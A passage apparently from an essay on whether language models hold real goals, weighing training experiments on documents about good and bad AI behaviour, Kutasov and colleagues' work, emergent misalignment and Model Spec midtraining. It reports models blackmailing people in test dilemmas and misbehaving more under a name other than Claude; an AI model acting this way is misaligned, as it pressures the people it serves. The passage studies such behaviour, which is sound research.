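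On multiple-choice questions similar to those the documents were based on, the three models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on examples of good AI behavior and the one trained on examples of bad behavior mostly behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, all three averaged about the same. In one test of concern for human wellbeing, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples.

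If a model had only a bundle of habits, we would expect the effect to fade as the situation became less familiar. But this fading is weak evidence that the model had no goals, because the documents may not have changed its goals. Someone who reads 230,000 stories about thieves may learn a lot about theft without wanting to steal. Researchers would need independent evidence that the training had changed the model's goal before they could count a narrow change against goal realism.

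Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents, with better results. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later training. The two projects can't be compared directly, because Kutasov and colleagues used different documents and a different model, which they then trained to behave harmlessly. Still, it seems important that their documents described one character in detail, while OpenAI's described what various fictional AIs did.

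Broad effects seem hard to produce reliably. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He leads a team at the company that reported the successes, so his assessment is a useful check on them.

Other results, such as emergent misalignment, show that training can have broader effects than developers intended. OpenAI, in separate work on beneficial behaviour, gives the example of models that learned to write insecure code. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models were first trained on documents describing different values, then given identical training in how to behave. Each model generalised from this later training towards the values described in its own documents. A list of the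 rewarded behaviours would not predict this difference, so the difference must come from something the models had learned earlier.

Many of these models changed more narrowly than we would expect if they had one central goal, and others changed more broadly than we would expect if their habits were wholly separate. Carlsmith's messy goals fit the results better, since training might alter a few of the habits and impulses behind such a goal or shift many of them together. But this view could fit almost any result, so testing it would require predicting which kinds of training have broad effects.

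Beliefs could also explain some of the broad changes. The constitution documents describe what Claude is like, so training on them may have changed what the model believes about the character it plays and left its goals alone. Kutasov and colleagues found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved more when a dilemma gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also found that, even after training on the documents, models answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. A model that simply aimed to play Claude would behave better in many situations once it learned that Claude behaves well. Someone who accepts that models have beliefs but very few goals could then explain the whole improvement by a new belief and a single unchanged desire, much like the one desire that Frankish allows.
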